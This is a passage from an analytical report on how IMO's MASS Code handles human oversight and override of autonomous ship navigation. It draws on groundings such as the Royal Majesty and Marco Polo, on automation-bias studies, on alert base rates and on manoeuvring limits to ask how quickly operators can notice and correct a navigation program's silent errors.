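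The distinction is harder to apply when a manoeuvre takes the ship off its planned track. The system should follow the route "within the pre-defined limits of allowable deviation" and alert the master if circumstances require it to depart from the plan. Read literally, the second requirement means an alert for every avoiding turn, since each one departs from the plan. A more practical reading requires an alert only when the system needs to exceed the limits. On either reading, the program has to alert the master but does not have to wait for a reply.

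The Code leaves the size of the limits to each ship's approval, and they can have awkward effects. A ship moving at speed *v* that turns away from its track by an angle *θ* for a time *t* ends up a distance *d* to one side:

*d* = *v* × *t* × sin *θ*

At 12 knots, the program's 30-degree turn, held for four and a half minutes, moves the ship about 830 metres sideways. Holding it for nine minutes, which would have cleared the barge, moves the ship about 1,670 metres. Under the practical reading, a 1,000-metre limit therefore requires an alert for the turn that avoids the barge but not for the one that hits it. A 500-metre limit would have produced an alert for both, giving the operator a reason to look at the ship, but it would also have produced many alerts about harmless turns.

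Several permitted turns can also add up to a new route. In heavy traffic, a program might avoid one vessel after another and end up several miles from the planned track without making any decision that clearly needed approval. The Code does not define the point at which this becomes a change to the voyage plan.

### What the override has to do

The Code relies on people being able to take over where the program may act first. It defines an override as taking control of functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. People should be able to override the navigation system from anywhere they can control the ship's navigation. The means of override should be simple to operate, be independent of the systems they control, and give the person control immediately.

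The override needs to be independent because the fault that makes it necessary could otherwise disable it. If the stop command ran through the software that plans the ship's track, a crash in that software would disable both. "Immediately" refers to how fast control passes to the human. A heavy ship still takes time to turn, and the person taking over may need several minutes to work out what to do.

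The requirement is in the third part of the Code, and a flag state may agree to waive chapters of that part, depending on what the ship does and how it operates. The second part always applies, and it requires every ship to have a human master with the means to intervene when necessary. A ship that nobody could override would therefore not comply, but a flag state might accept a slower or less independent override than the third part describes.

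The master's approval of the voyage plan is also in the third part, and the second part has no equivalent. A flag state could therefore waive prior approval more completely than it could waive the ability to intervene, even though prior approval is the stricter form of control.

### What the humans have to be able to do

An override also needs someone ready to use it. The Code gives oversight duties to the onboard crew and remote operators responsible for managing the ship's operations. They should be able to supervise the system, understand its outputs, verify the decisions it initiates "as appropriate", and intervene if required.

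The Code states that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations, so the same people should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome of the task. They should have ample time and enough information to become aware of the situation, assume responsibility and exercise control. IMO's definition of situational awareness includes perceiving the ship's surroundings, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next.

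A separate chapter sets matching requirements for the software. It should give people accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information, and let them check at any time whether its output is accurate and its performance effective. People should also be able to take over, or adjust what the system is doing, quickly enough to minimise risk and disruption.

Nearly all these provisions concern what people are able to do. None clearly requires anyone to look at a particular manoeuvre, so the provisions can be read in two very different ways.

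| Provision | Strict reading | Permissive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Verify decisions "as appropriate" | A human checks any decision that could cause serious harm | The company settles in advance which decisions need a check, and may choose none |
| "Always" be prepared to take over | Someone follows the ship closely enough to step in at any moment | Someone qualified is on duty and responds when called |
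| Take over without risk to the task | The operator has no other work that could delay a takeover | The takeover procedure has worked in tests |
| Have "ample time" | The time starts when a person learns of the problem | The time starts when a person could first take control |
| Check the system "at any time" | People regularly make such checks | The equipment for making them exists |

### Whether an unwatched ship can comply

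Other parts of the Code support the strict reading. One of its stated objectives is to require human oversight and control of the ship's operations. It also calls for "an appropriate and effective watch", which remote operators may keep from shore. Companies should design watchkeeping duties so that people stay attentive. Autonomous ships must also comply with COLREG, including its look-out rule. On this reading, a ship breaks the rules whenever nobody is watching, even if nothing goes wrong.

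The best evidence for the permissive reading is the Code's definition of an "agent", which can be a human or software and can be responsible for supervising as well as performing an action. Before a ship is approved, the company has to describe how it will operate in a "concept of operations". This document should identify which agents supervise each autonomous function, and IMO's template for it allows supervision by "human and/or software", so one program could supervise another. The Code also provides for a single workstation that presents alerts from several ships, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that each ship needs its own continuous observer.

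Supervision by software can't replace the human duties, though. Crew and remote operators must understand the system's outputs and be prepared to take over, whatever the concept of operations assigns to a program. A second program that used the same filtered radar picture would also have missed the barge and confirmed that the turn was safe.

Neither reading fits every provision. It would be strange for the strict one to let a company name software as a supervisor, and "always" and "effective watch" would add very little under the permissive one. The most plausible reading is that each ship needs a qualified person who is on duty and free to take over, but who does not have to be looking at the ship when the program acts. A ship would then break the Code if nobody was on duty, but might not if its operator was checking another screen.

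On that reading, it is doubtful that one operator can be responsible for six ships, because a person dealing with a problem on one ship is not really prepared to take over another. The flag state should have considered this before approving the arrangement, because the company has to submit a summary of which tasks people do and which machines do, detailed enough to evaluate the operators' expected workload. The Code gives the example of a centre approved to control one ship. If the company adds a second, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind its approval. Assigning six ships to one operator should therefore require good evidence, though the Code sets no maximum.

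The clearest breaches on the night of the crossing were that the software gave inaccurate information, labelling the tug a single small vessel, and that the navigation system lacked adequate awareness of its surroundings. Neither breach had anything to do with the number of ships. Both would have been breaches even with an operator watching every turn, though that operator could have noticed them in time.

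Limits on where and when the ship operates might not have helped either. The template for the concept of operations suggests limiting traffic density, for example to a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. A tug on its own in open water would have met almost any such limit.

If anyone is on board, the Code requires the master to be on board too, so the master of the Polaris ore carrier could not be ashore. The bridge could still be empty, with the master asleep and the officer on call in a cabin. Under the strict reading, someone else, perhaps a remote operator, would then have to keep the watch. Under the intermediate reading, the officer on call might be enough if the program gives more warning than the officer needs to reach the bridge, adjust to the dark and understand the traffic. The crew response times that Polaris plans to supply could show how much warning the officer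 needs, but not whether the program recognises every situation in which it should call.

In practice, the flag state chooses between these readings when it approves a ship. The record that comes with the ship's safety certificate has a column for how and from where each autonomous function is supervised in each phase of the voyage, so an inspector could see what the flag state accepted. Two flag states could accept different arrangements for identical ships, and both could reasonably claim to have followed the Code.

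### Class societies and European law

Classification societies are more specific about supervision, but their categories don't match the Code's provisions. Under DNV's supervised autonomy, the system keeps an operator informed of planned actions. The Code requires the navigation system to make its information and analysis accessible only "as necessary", and does not require it to announce a turn in advance. A ship could comply with the Code while giving its operator less information than DNV's category requires. The permissive reading of the Code would allow DNV's full autonomy, which would be very difficult to justify under the strict reading.

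ABS divides decision-making into four stages that nearly match the four kinds of "control action" in the Code: acquiring information, analysing it, making decisions and implementing actions. A ship's designer and the flag state can therefore use the same terms to describe which tasks the program performs. But the stages do not show whether anyone is watching, so they need to describe supervision separately.

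In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), ABS's vice president for technology, writes that attention is moving from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards a range of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations. Kei describes autonomy as a continuum that still relies on human involvement, on board or ashore. Every arrangement the Code permits relies on such involvement, but involvement requires much less than supervision does. For example, a master who approved the voyage plan on Monday is involved in the voyage but may know nothing about a turn the ship makes on Thursday night.

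The EU AI Act's article on human oversight does not apply directly to products under the Marine Equipment Directive. The European Commission only has to take the article into account when it sets technical standards for those products.

### Objections to the Code

During the May session, delegations that helped finish the Code called for effective human oversight in every mode of operation, and the Cook Islands complained that the draft gave too little consideration to the human element. Saudi Arabia had proposed adding provisions on the interaction between people and automation, but the committee deferred the proposal to the experience-building phase, according to IMO's report. This was a reasonable way to finish the text on time, but it postponed the subject that matters most to the dispute over unsupervised ships.

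Another objection is that the draft Code used inconsistent terms for the people overseeing the ship. In IMO's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the International Association of Classification Societies found "remote operator", "ROC operator" (remote operations centre operator), "operator" and "human operator" in the draft, but could not agree among themselves on this point. The adopted Code defines only "remote operator", yet its chapter on alerts still uses "human operator".

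The Code's definition of a remote operator could matter in a legal dispute. It covers a qualified person whose job is to operate some or all of a ship's functions from a remote centre. A company might employ someone ashore only to watch screens and call a colleague when something looks wrong. It isn't clear that this person operates anything, so the duty to be prepared to take over might fall only on the colleague, who isn't watching the screens.

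Delegations also disagreed about the legal status of the remote centre. The Code lets a flag state treat the centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the international watchkeeping standards for seafarers can apply to remote operators. One delegation objected that nobody yet has enough experience with these centres to decide whether they should be treated this way. The objection is partly reasonable, since an operator ashore depends entirely on the data the ship sends. But without a provision like this, a flag state would have less reason to hold remote operators to the watchkeeping rules that officers on board must follow.

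One state argued that work on autonomous ships must respect the responsibilities of flag states and masters under the law of the sea. It also wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, possibly including strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for ships with higher levels of autonomy. The adopted preamble requires the Code to conform to the law of the sea but does not mention liability. The Code requires a human master in every mode of operation, which settles a question that was open when Mandrioli looked for a legal basis for human control in the rules about masters. Because the Code is not mandatory, it cannot yet oblige a state to insist on a human master.

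The industry body Shipping Australia is more concerned about the evidence that governments will use to write the mandatory version. In *IMO's autonomous ship code*, it warns that this evidence may come mainly from narrow, promotional trials in highly controlled conditions, and could create false confidence. It argues that confidence should depend less on routine operation than on what happens when something goes wrong, including with connectivity, handovers and intervention by remote operators.

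The working group is due to design a reporting template in December. If the template requires companies to report how long their operators took to notice a problem and take over, governments will have a basis for deciding what "ample time" means. If it covers only accidents and equipment failures, they will learn very little about whether anyone was prepared to step in.

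## How a wrong decision is noticed after the ship has acted

People can learn of an autonomous ship's mistake when the program detects it, an alarm sounds, a remote operator checks on the ship, someone on another ship or ashore calls, or an engineer finds it in the logs afterwards.

All of these work best on announced faults, where equipment stops working or a measurement leaves its permitted range and the system reports it. A silent error is harder to catch because the equipment works normally while the program assigns high confidence to a wrong conclusion, as it did with the barge. An announced fault can become a silent error if someone acknowledges the alarm and the system keeps using a bad estimate.

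Much of the evidence comes from accidents on ships that had crews. Some of the causes, such as an officer falling asleep, do not apply to an autonomous navigation system. But the system can work from a false position just as an autopilot can, and a remote operator can trust a screen as readily as an officer on the bridge. The crews also had windows, a lookout and the feel of the hull, which an operator ashore would lack. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, expects remote operators to depend more on their systems because they lack such physical cues.

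### When the check shares the mistake

In June 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. About an hour after departure, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. This estimate left out the wind and sea, which were steadily pushing the ship west-southwest. When the ship ran aground near Nantucket the next evening, it was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. According to the report, nobody had noticed the problem for more than 34 hours, almost the whole voyage. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

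The autopilot had a check for bad positions. It worked out the ship's position by dead reckoning, compared it with the receiver's, and sounded a loud alarm if the two were more than 200 metres apart. But the receiver was now using dead reckoning too, with the same compass and speed sensor, so the two positions agreed almost exactly even though both were wrong.

The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The autopilot's designers assumed that a device identifying itself as GPS would send only satellite positions. The receiver's designers assumed that any equipment using its data would check the mark. The NTSB thought the autopilot's manufacturer should have programmed it to do so.

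Comparing the receiver's position with the autopilot's own calculation catches sudden disagreements, and the crew had often heard the alarm when the satellite signal became unreliable for a few minutes. The comparison misses any error that affects both positions. It could also miss an error that grows slowly, because the autopilot restarted its calculation from the receiver's position whenever the two were within 200 metres of each other. The calculated position could therefore follow a gradually drifting false one without setting off the alarm.

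This weakness matters when someone deliberately interferes with satellite navigation. Jamming blocks the signal, so a receiver can usually report that it has lost its position, but spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, so the receiver may show a believable position and give no warning.

The Royal Majesty carried equipment that could have exposed the error. A second receiver, which used radio stations on land, showed the correct position at the grounding site, but the autopilot could use only one receiver at a time and never compared the two. The depth alarm was normally set to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. Someone had left it at zero, the setting used in harbours to keep it from sounding constantly. The NTSB estimates that the normal setting might have warned the officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

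A useful check on an autonomous ship therefore has to use different evidence from the program it checks. In the crossing with the tug, separate software could have counted the three lights in the original camera picture and raised an alert about a long tow. It would have missed the tow if it had received only the single merged light that the navigation program used.

IMO's MASS Code requires this kind of independence for some other hazards. The means of detecting a fire should be independent of the means of confirming it, and a separate function or a human should be able to supervise the system that monitors the ship's stability. The navigation chapter requires an independent override but no independent check on the system's picture of the ship's surroundings, which seems a serious omission.

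### Alarms that people acknowledge, and alarms that never sound

The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) describes a grounding in which the alarms worked. In October 2023 the ferry Marco Polo was sailing along the Swedish coast with 75 people on board. At two in the morning an old GPS receiver mishandled a change of date, reset its calendar to March 2004 and stopped supplying a usable position. Interference was not the cause, since a Swedish monitoring service recorded no GPS disruption in the area and the ship's other receiver worked normally throughout.

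Alarms sounded repeatedly on several systems over ten minutes, just as one officer was handing over to another. The officer going off duty knew the receiver had lost its signal and assumed the other officer knew too. The lookout told the new officer that one radar had no position, and the officer concluded that only that radar was affected. The crew acknowledged every alarm but did not restore the position.

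The electronic chart had meanwhile switched to dead reckoning. Once someone had acknowledged the alarm, the only sign of the switch was a small label in a sidebar, while the ship's symbol moved along the planned route. The ferry itself drifted west and passed on the wrong side of an island. At 05:13 it ran over a shoal, slowed from 17 knots to 9 and shook for about 20 seconds. The crew did not realise that they had touched the bottom, and eleven minutes later the ferry ran hard aground. By one estimate, the accident spilled between 49 and 81 cubic metres of oil.

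The MASS Code's chapter on alerts addresses some of these problems by calling for only one alert per situation, if practicable. Each alert should contain enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do, and the system should keep the number of alerts, especially urgent ones, low. On the Marco Polo, a single alert listing the chart and both radars would have been hard to mistake for a fault in one radar. A designer could also keep a large warning on the chart until the position returned, even after someone acknowledged the alarm.

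Under the Code, only the operator in charge of a task should be able to acknowledge or silence its alerts, though other workstations may display them and the master should always receive them. A workstation that covers several ships should group alerts by ship and let the operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. Abnormal situations that involve more than one ship should count as alarms. This is sensible because ships with the same software can fail together. Several other vessels with the Marco Polo's model of receiver and software reportedly had the same date problem. With a fault like that, an operator with six identical ships could lose the position of all six at once.

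The Code also gives examples of alerts specific to autonomous ships:

- The ship enters a fallback state, needs to enter one, or cannot.
- An equipment failure affects the ship's functions or makes operating it much riskier.
- A critical system leaves, or is about to leave, the conditions it was designed for.
- Something fails at the remote operations centre, such as its power or communications.

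All of these depend on equipment detecting that something is wrong, so none would have sounded in the crossing with the tug. Under the Code, a system should be able to detect whether it is within its design conditions. But the program could test only the conditions it measured, and a clear night with one small vessel in sight would have passed that test.

A bridge watch alarm monitors the officer instead of the ship. It sounds unless the officer regularly shows activity, for example by pressing a button. In May 2025 the container ship NCL Salten ran ashore near Trondheim at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin. *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* (Schuler, 2025) reported that the second officer admitted falling asleep while alone on watch. He should have changed course on entering the fjord but did not, according to a report by the Norwegian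 news agency NTB quoted by CBS News (2025). The officer said that no alarm had sounded, and Norwegian inspectors confirmed that the watch alarm was off, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025).

Crews disable other safeguards too. With their report on the 2021 grounding of the cargo ship BBC Marmara, British investigators issued a safety flyer on common themes from accidents in which people had bypassed navigational safeguards (MAIB's *BBC Marmara report and safety flyer published* (2023)). Smaller ships may have no watch alarm. After a skipper fell asleep and ran aground in 2014, AIBN's *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (2015) recommended that Norway require some barrier against skippers falling asleep on cargo ships under 150 gross tonnage, which were not required to have one.

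A company could put a watch alarm on a remote operator's desk. It would detect an operator who had fallen asleep, but not one who was awake and busy with another ship.

Other alarms respond only to the accident itself. In February 2025 a fisherman working alone fell overboard from the Ingun in northern Norway. The boat kept its course and speed for almost two hours, until it grounded and sank. The rescue began when the sinking set off an emergency beacon, according to NSIA's *Report on marine accident with fall over board from the fishing vessel* (2026). Such an alarm works even if nobody has recognised the original mistake, but it comes too late for an override to prevent the accident.

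### How many alerts are real

Adding more alarms has a cost, because wrong decisions are rare and even a good detector will sometimes flag sound ones. Suppose a separate program reviews every decision an autonomous ship makes. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer flags, and *f* the share of sound decisions that it flags by mistake. The probability that an alert is real is then:

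*P*(wrong given an alert) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose one decision in 10,000 is wrong, and the reviewer flags 90 per cent of wrong decisions and 1 per cent of sound ones. In a million decisions, the reviewer flags 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 sound ones. Of these 10,089 flagged decisions, only 90 are wrong, or about one in 112.

If six ships each make 50 decisions a day, their operator will get about three alerts a day. On average, one alert every 37 days will point to a real error, and the reviewer will miss an error about once every eleven months. An operator can very easily get into the habit of dismissing every alert without looking, because doing so will be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

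The reviewer is still useful. If checking an alert takes a minute, the operator spends a little under two hours on checks for every real error found, which is a small burden compared with a collision. But the operator has to check the hundredth alert as carefully as the first.

The table shows how different detectors would perform on the same million decisions.

| Detector | False alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Errors missed |
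|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of errors and 1% of sound decisions | 9,999 | 90 | 1 in 112 | 10 |
| Flags every error and 1% of sound decisions | 9,999 | 100 | 1 in 101 | 0 |
| Flags 90% of errors and 0.1% of sound decisions | 1,000 | 90 | 1 in 12 | 10 |
| Two independent detectors like the one in the top row, with an alert only if both agree | 100 | 81 | Nearly 1 in 2 | 19 |

Nearly all alerts come from sound decisions, so reducing false alarms does far more to make an alert believable than catching every error, which hardly helps. Requiring two detectors to agree makes alerts much more believable, but it nearly doubles the number of missed errors. This method works this well only if the detectors make their mistakes independently, and the Royal Majesty's two position estimates did not.

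The 90 per cent figure is an average over all kinds of error. A reviewer that used the same clutter filter as the navigation program could catch nearly every other kind of error and still miss every low barge.

### A remote operator looking in

An operator who checks on a ship without waiting for an alert can catch errors that the system has not recognised. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* distinguishes two kinds of remote supervisor. A backup operator follows the incoming information and decides whether to take over, while a passive-control operator stays on standby until the system requests help, and so has no chance of catching these errors.

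Backup operators have a difficult job because people are poor at watching for rare events. In an experiment Norman Mackworth described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move round a dial, one step a second, for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it jumped a double step, which happened about 24 times an hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

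Help from a machine can make people less observant, an effect called automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right and some without it. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded only 59 per cent of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97 per cent of the time. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

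People miss more of an automatic system's failures when they have other work to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to steer and manage fuel in a simulator while also catching any engine problems that an automatic monitoring system missed. They caught only about a third of these problems when the system's reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when it kept changing. When people had only the engines to watch, they caught nearly all of them. This suggests that an operator at a remote centre may be a reasonable safeguard for one ship if they have no other duties, but perhaps not if they are also responsible for five other ships.

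The Royal Majesty's officers behaved much like the people in these experiments. Their GPS had worked well for three and a half years. When the receiver switched to dead reckoning, it showed the change in small letters and chirped for one second in a room behind the main console. The officers had come to rely on the autopilot's loud alarm instead. The NTSB calls this a primary/backup inversion, in which people rely mainly on the backup warning and stop checking the original source. The officers also plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but this was not an independent check because they took the positions from the same GPS receiver.

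None of these experiments used professional ship operators, and the failures in them came far more often than a serious error would at sea. People might watch more carefully when lives depend on it. But errors that come once a month are probably harder to notice than ones that come several times an hour, and a night shift is much longer than a laboratory session.

Giving operators more to do could help them stay alert. In 2020 the skipper of the fishing vessel Stian-Andre fell asleep while an automatic system steered along a planned route without needing any input from him. NSIA's *Report on the foundering of fishing vessel Stian-Andre* (2021) concludes that steering by hand near port would have helped keep him awake, because it takes more attention. A remote operator could likewise take over for difficult stretches, but only on one ship at a time.

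In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain tested how many vehicles one person can handle. They had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16, the operators had significantly worse situational awareness and did significantly worse on three measures of performance. Cummings and Guerlain also suggested that performance falls once an operator is busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

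The missile operators were responding to tasks on a screen, and a silent error doesn't create a task, so the comparison with them doesn't show that six ships are few enough for one operator. Noticing a silent error depends more on how often the operator looks at each ship when nothing seems wrong. An operator who gives each of six ships two minutes in turn is away from any one of them for ten minutes. In the crossing with the tug, that operator would have looked at the ship at some point in the fourteen minutes after the turn. If an engine alarm on another ship had taken up a quarter of an hour, the operator might not have looked at all in that time. A company could therefore limit how long any ship goes without being checked, as well as how many ships each person has. The limit would do little good if the operator only glanced at the planned track.

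### What explanation displays can add

What the operator sees during those two minutes depends on the display. The review of decision support, which covers 100 studies, describes displays that show how close another vessel will come and when, which COLREG rule the program is applying, and how sensitive its plan is to changes. It also cites the view that such systems should present their decisions with the reasons and alternatives.

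Such displays help an operator spot bad reasoning from correct facts, but they help much less when the reasoning is sound and the facts are wrong. If the program had treated the tug as a vessel it was overtaking, an operator could have seen the wrong rule on the screen. An explanation of the actual turn would have read roughly "small vessel crossing from starboard, give way, pass astern." Each step follows from the one before, so an operator who read it might have trusted the turn more.

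The Royal Majesty had no explanation display, but its radar screen showed a detailed map with the ship exactly on its route. The NTSB concluded that the officers were "sailing the map display". One officer saw a buoy on the radar at about the expected time and place and took it for the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The buoy he saw probably marked a wreck about 17 miles west of that entrance. The next officer never saw the second buoy on the route but told the master that he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track.

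A display that also showed the evidence the program had rejected would help more with silent errors. In the crossing with the tug, it could have marked a faint echo about 900 metres behind the tug, moving at the same speed and in the same direction. Showing every rejected echo would fill the screen with echoes from waves, so designers would have to choose which to show, perhaps only those that keep pace with a nearby vessel. The review proposes a display that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts how much it explains. That could prevent overload, but it might also hide a detail the operator needed.

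### Other ships and people ashore

People outside the ship can catch silent errors because they do not depend on its sensors or software. In the crossing with the tug, the tug's crew knew the most about the barge and could have radioed the autonomous ship as soon as its new course worried them.

Almost two hours before the Royal Majesty grounded, fishermen saw it where large cruise ships rarely went. One crew radioed the ship, identifying it by the position where they saw it. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the officer on watch did not respond. The call did not sound urgent, the fishermen were also talking among themselves in Portuguese, and the position was about 17 miles from where the officer believed his ship was, so the call would have seemed meant for another ship.

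The ship's own lookouts had no more success. They reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The officer acknowledged each report but did nothing about it. The red lights were on Nantucket, and nobody on the bridge expected the ship to be near the island.

Ships now broadcast their identity and position automatically, so people ashore can often see which vessel is in the wrong place. The Marco Polo's broadcast used its working GPS receiver, so its correct position was available to everyone else while its own chart showed a false one. When the master called the Swedish rescue centre an hour after running hard aground, the operator looked up the ship's track and told him it appeared to be on a shoal. The master replied that the chart showed 30 metres of water. He accepted that the ship was aground only after the centre called back and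 asked him to check the position on a paper chart.

An outside warning therefore helps only if the person who receives it is willing to doubt the screen. It works better if the caller suggests a check that does not depend on the screen, as the rescue centre did. A remote operator could look at the picture from the ship's camera, if it covers the right area.

People outside the ship may not be watching either. When a container ship and a tanker collided, British investigators found that neither had a lookout, according to The Loadstar's *'No lookouts on either ship' says MAIB report on box ship-tanker collision*. SHK points out that no Swedish authority both actively monitors GPS and has the job of warning people about disruptions.

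Seeing the danger from outside doesn't help if nobody on the ship can respond. A neighbour saw the NCL Salten heading straight for the shore (Marine Link's *Cargo Ship Crashes Into Front Garden of Norwegian House* (2025)), but its only officer on watch was asleep. Under the MASS Code, a remote control station should be able to communicate through an autonomous ship, so a tug's call could reach an operator ashore. An operator with six ships would have to listen to six radios, possibly with calls in different languages and from busy waters. Software could pick out calls that mention a ship's name or position, but it would probably have missed the fishermen's call in 1995 because the position they gave did not match the one on the ship's own equipment.

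### Logs read afterwards

Logs can reveal an error before it causes an accident. The Royal Majesty's log had contained signs of the GPS failure since the first afternoon. An automatic recorder at the back of the bridge was printing courses that alternated between 197 and 000 degrees, while the ship was steering about 336. Anyone who had compared the printout with the compass would have had more than a day to find the problem.

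The MASS Code requires enough data to reconstruct a ship's operations completely, including its automated decisions. Ships should keep the data for a set period of at least 30 days and give it to investigators on request. Annual surveys should also include an inspection of operating records, as appropriate, but a company that kept data only for the minimum period would have deleted most of the year's data before the survey. The Code does not clearly require anyone to search the logs of uneventful voyages for mistakes.

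Logs can also be incomplete or wrong. The Marco Polo's recorder stored a radar picture showing the ferry passing between the island and the mainland, but it had no GPS data for the period and had recorded the engine data incorrectly. On an autonomous ship, a log of the program's conclusions would repeat the program's mistakes, so a reviewer also needs the original camera and radar pictures, which might still show the tug's three lights and the barge's weak echo.

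Suppose an autonomous ship had turned behind a tug on an earlier voyage and happened to miss its barge by 300 metres. No alarm would have sounded, and the operator would have had no reason to remember the turn. But an engineer who compared a sample of camera pictures with the program's labels could have found that the program was merging the lights, and corrected the software on every ship that used it. The engineer would have to sample ordinary voyages, because a search limited to alarms and reported near misses would not have included this one.

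## How much time is left to override

An engineer who finds a mistake in old logs can take weeks to correct the software. An operator who finds one while the ship is still carrying it out may have only minutes, and the radio link and the ship's slow turn use up some of them. For an override to prevent the harm, all of the following has to fit between the error and the collision:

*n* + *k* + *a* + *d* + *c* + *s* < *h*

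An override can prevent the harm only if *n* + *k* + *a* + *d* + *c* + *s* < *h*, where *h* is the time from the error to the harm. Here *n* is the time until someone notices the error, *k* the delay on the link between ship and shore, *a* the time the operator needs to regain awareness of the situation, *d* the time to decide what to do, *c* the time to enter the command, and *s* the time the ship needs to respond.

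In the crossing with the tug, *h* was about fourteen minutes. A 200-metre ship at 12 knots should need about two and a half minutes to turn away, so a command given as late as eleven minutes after the program's turn would still have worked. The operator lost all of that time to *n*. Many encounters leave much less time, and then the other terms matter too.

### The response deadline

The response deadline is the latest moment when a human command can still prevent the harm. It comes *h* − *s* seconds after the error, because the ship needs the last *s* seconds to respond.

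Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, express the deadline as a length of time. For them it is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself in a given situation. They compare it with the maximum response time, the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, become aware of the situation and be ready to act. Operators can safely leave the controls only while

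maximum response time < response deadline

Rough estimates of the maximum response time are one minute for someone who is awake but busy with another task, and 20 minutes for a crew that has to wake up and get to the bridge. The actual times depend on each ship's procedures.

A company can check this condition for a particular ship, crew and stretch of water. The levels of automation used for cars offer no such test because, as Rødseth (2022) points out in *Who will be first*, they do not define exactly when a driver needs to take over, except at the highest level, where the driver never has to. Rødseth and colleagues also think ships suit this kind of shared control better than cars do, since most merchant ships move slowly and have more room to manoeuvre.

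Someone has to know the deadline, which can be hard to calculate. If the automation cannot calculate it, Rødseth and colleagues leave operators to judge how long they can be away. Other ships make the calculation harder, because no program can predict with certainty what the person steering one of them will do.

A silent error defeats the calculation altogether. In the crossing with the tug, the program would have predicted a long quiet period while the real deadline was less than twelve minutes away. The maximum response time also counts from an alert, and none came. For an override after a silent error, the condition therefore has to include the time it takes to notice:

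noticing time + maximum response time < response deadline

An earlier version of the idea, in Rødseth's 2018 paper in Lee and Rødseth's collection, used the longest time the operator is allowed before the ship moves to a fallback state on its own. A designer can set that allowance without observing operators, but a company can learn how long they actually need only by timing them. Even a long allowance is useless if operators regularly exceed it.

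### What the ship needs for itself

IMO's *Standards for ship manoeuvrability* (resolution MSC.137(76), adopted in 2002) limit how sluggish a ship may be. They cover ships of 100 metres or more built since 2004, and chemical tankers and gas carriers of any length. The table applies the limits to a 200-metre ship.

| Manoeuvre | What the test measures | Limit | For a 200-metre ship |
|---|---|---|---|
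| Hard turn, normally with 35 degrees of rudder | Distance made good along the old course by the time the heading has changed 90 degrees (the "advance") | 4.5 lengths | 900 m |
| The same turn, continued | Distance to the side by the time the ship has reversed its heading | 5 lengths | 1,000 m |
| Gentle turn with 10 degrees of rudder | Distance travelled before the heading has changed 10 degrees | 2.5 lengths | 500 m |
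| Engines full astern | Distance travelled before the ship stops | 15 lengths, or up to 20 for very large ships if the flag state agrees | 3,000 m, or up to 4,000 m |

At 15 knots (7.7 metres per second), a ship covers 500 metres in 65 seconds. An operator who orders a gentle turn may therefore wait a minute before the heading changes by 10 degrees, and could easily think in the meantime that the command has not worked.

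When the program acts without prior approval, the ship may already be turning the wrong way by the time the operator overrides it. Suppose the program starts a wrong turn with 10 degrees of rudder, and the operator reverses the rudder when the heading has changed by 10 degrees. For a 200-metre ship at 15 knots, the standards allow up to 18 degrees of further swing in the wrong direction before the ship starts to come back. If the program had waited for approval, the ship would still have been on its old heading.

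Stopping rarely prevents a collision at these distances. If two such ships are 3 nautical miles apart and heading straight for each other at 15 knots, they will meet in six minutes. If one of them immediately goes full astern and slows evenly over 3,000 metres, this delays the collision by less than a minute and makes the impact gentler. Turning instead could prevent the collision.

The limits apply to a fully loaded ship in deep, calm water. IMO's *Explanatory Notes to the Standards for Ship Manoeuvrability* (2002) warn that the standards can't be used directly to judge how a ship will manoeuvre in other conditions, which are often the realistic ones. The seabed, channel banks and passing ships all strongly affect handling, and wind and waves can matter a great deal, especially for smaller ships. A ship can also meet the standards through model tests or computer predictions even if it does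 somewhat worse in its sea trials. A company calculating a response deadline should therefore use its own ship's trial results, with a margin for shallow water and weather.

### Two ships meeting head-on

For example, two 200-metre ships are approaching each other at 15 knots each. When they are 3 nautical miles apart, the program on one ship wrongly predicts that the other will pass clear, and keeps its own ship on course. COLREG requires both ships to turn to starboard in this situation, but in this example the other ship does nothing.

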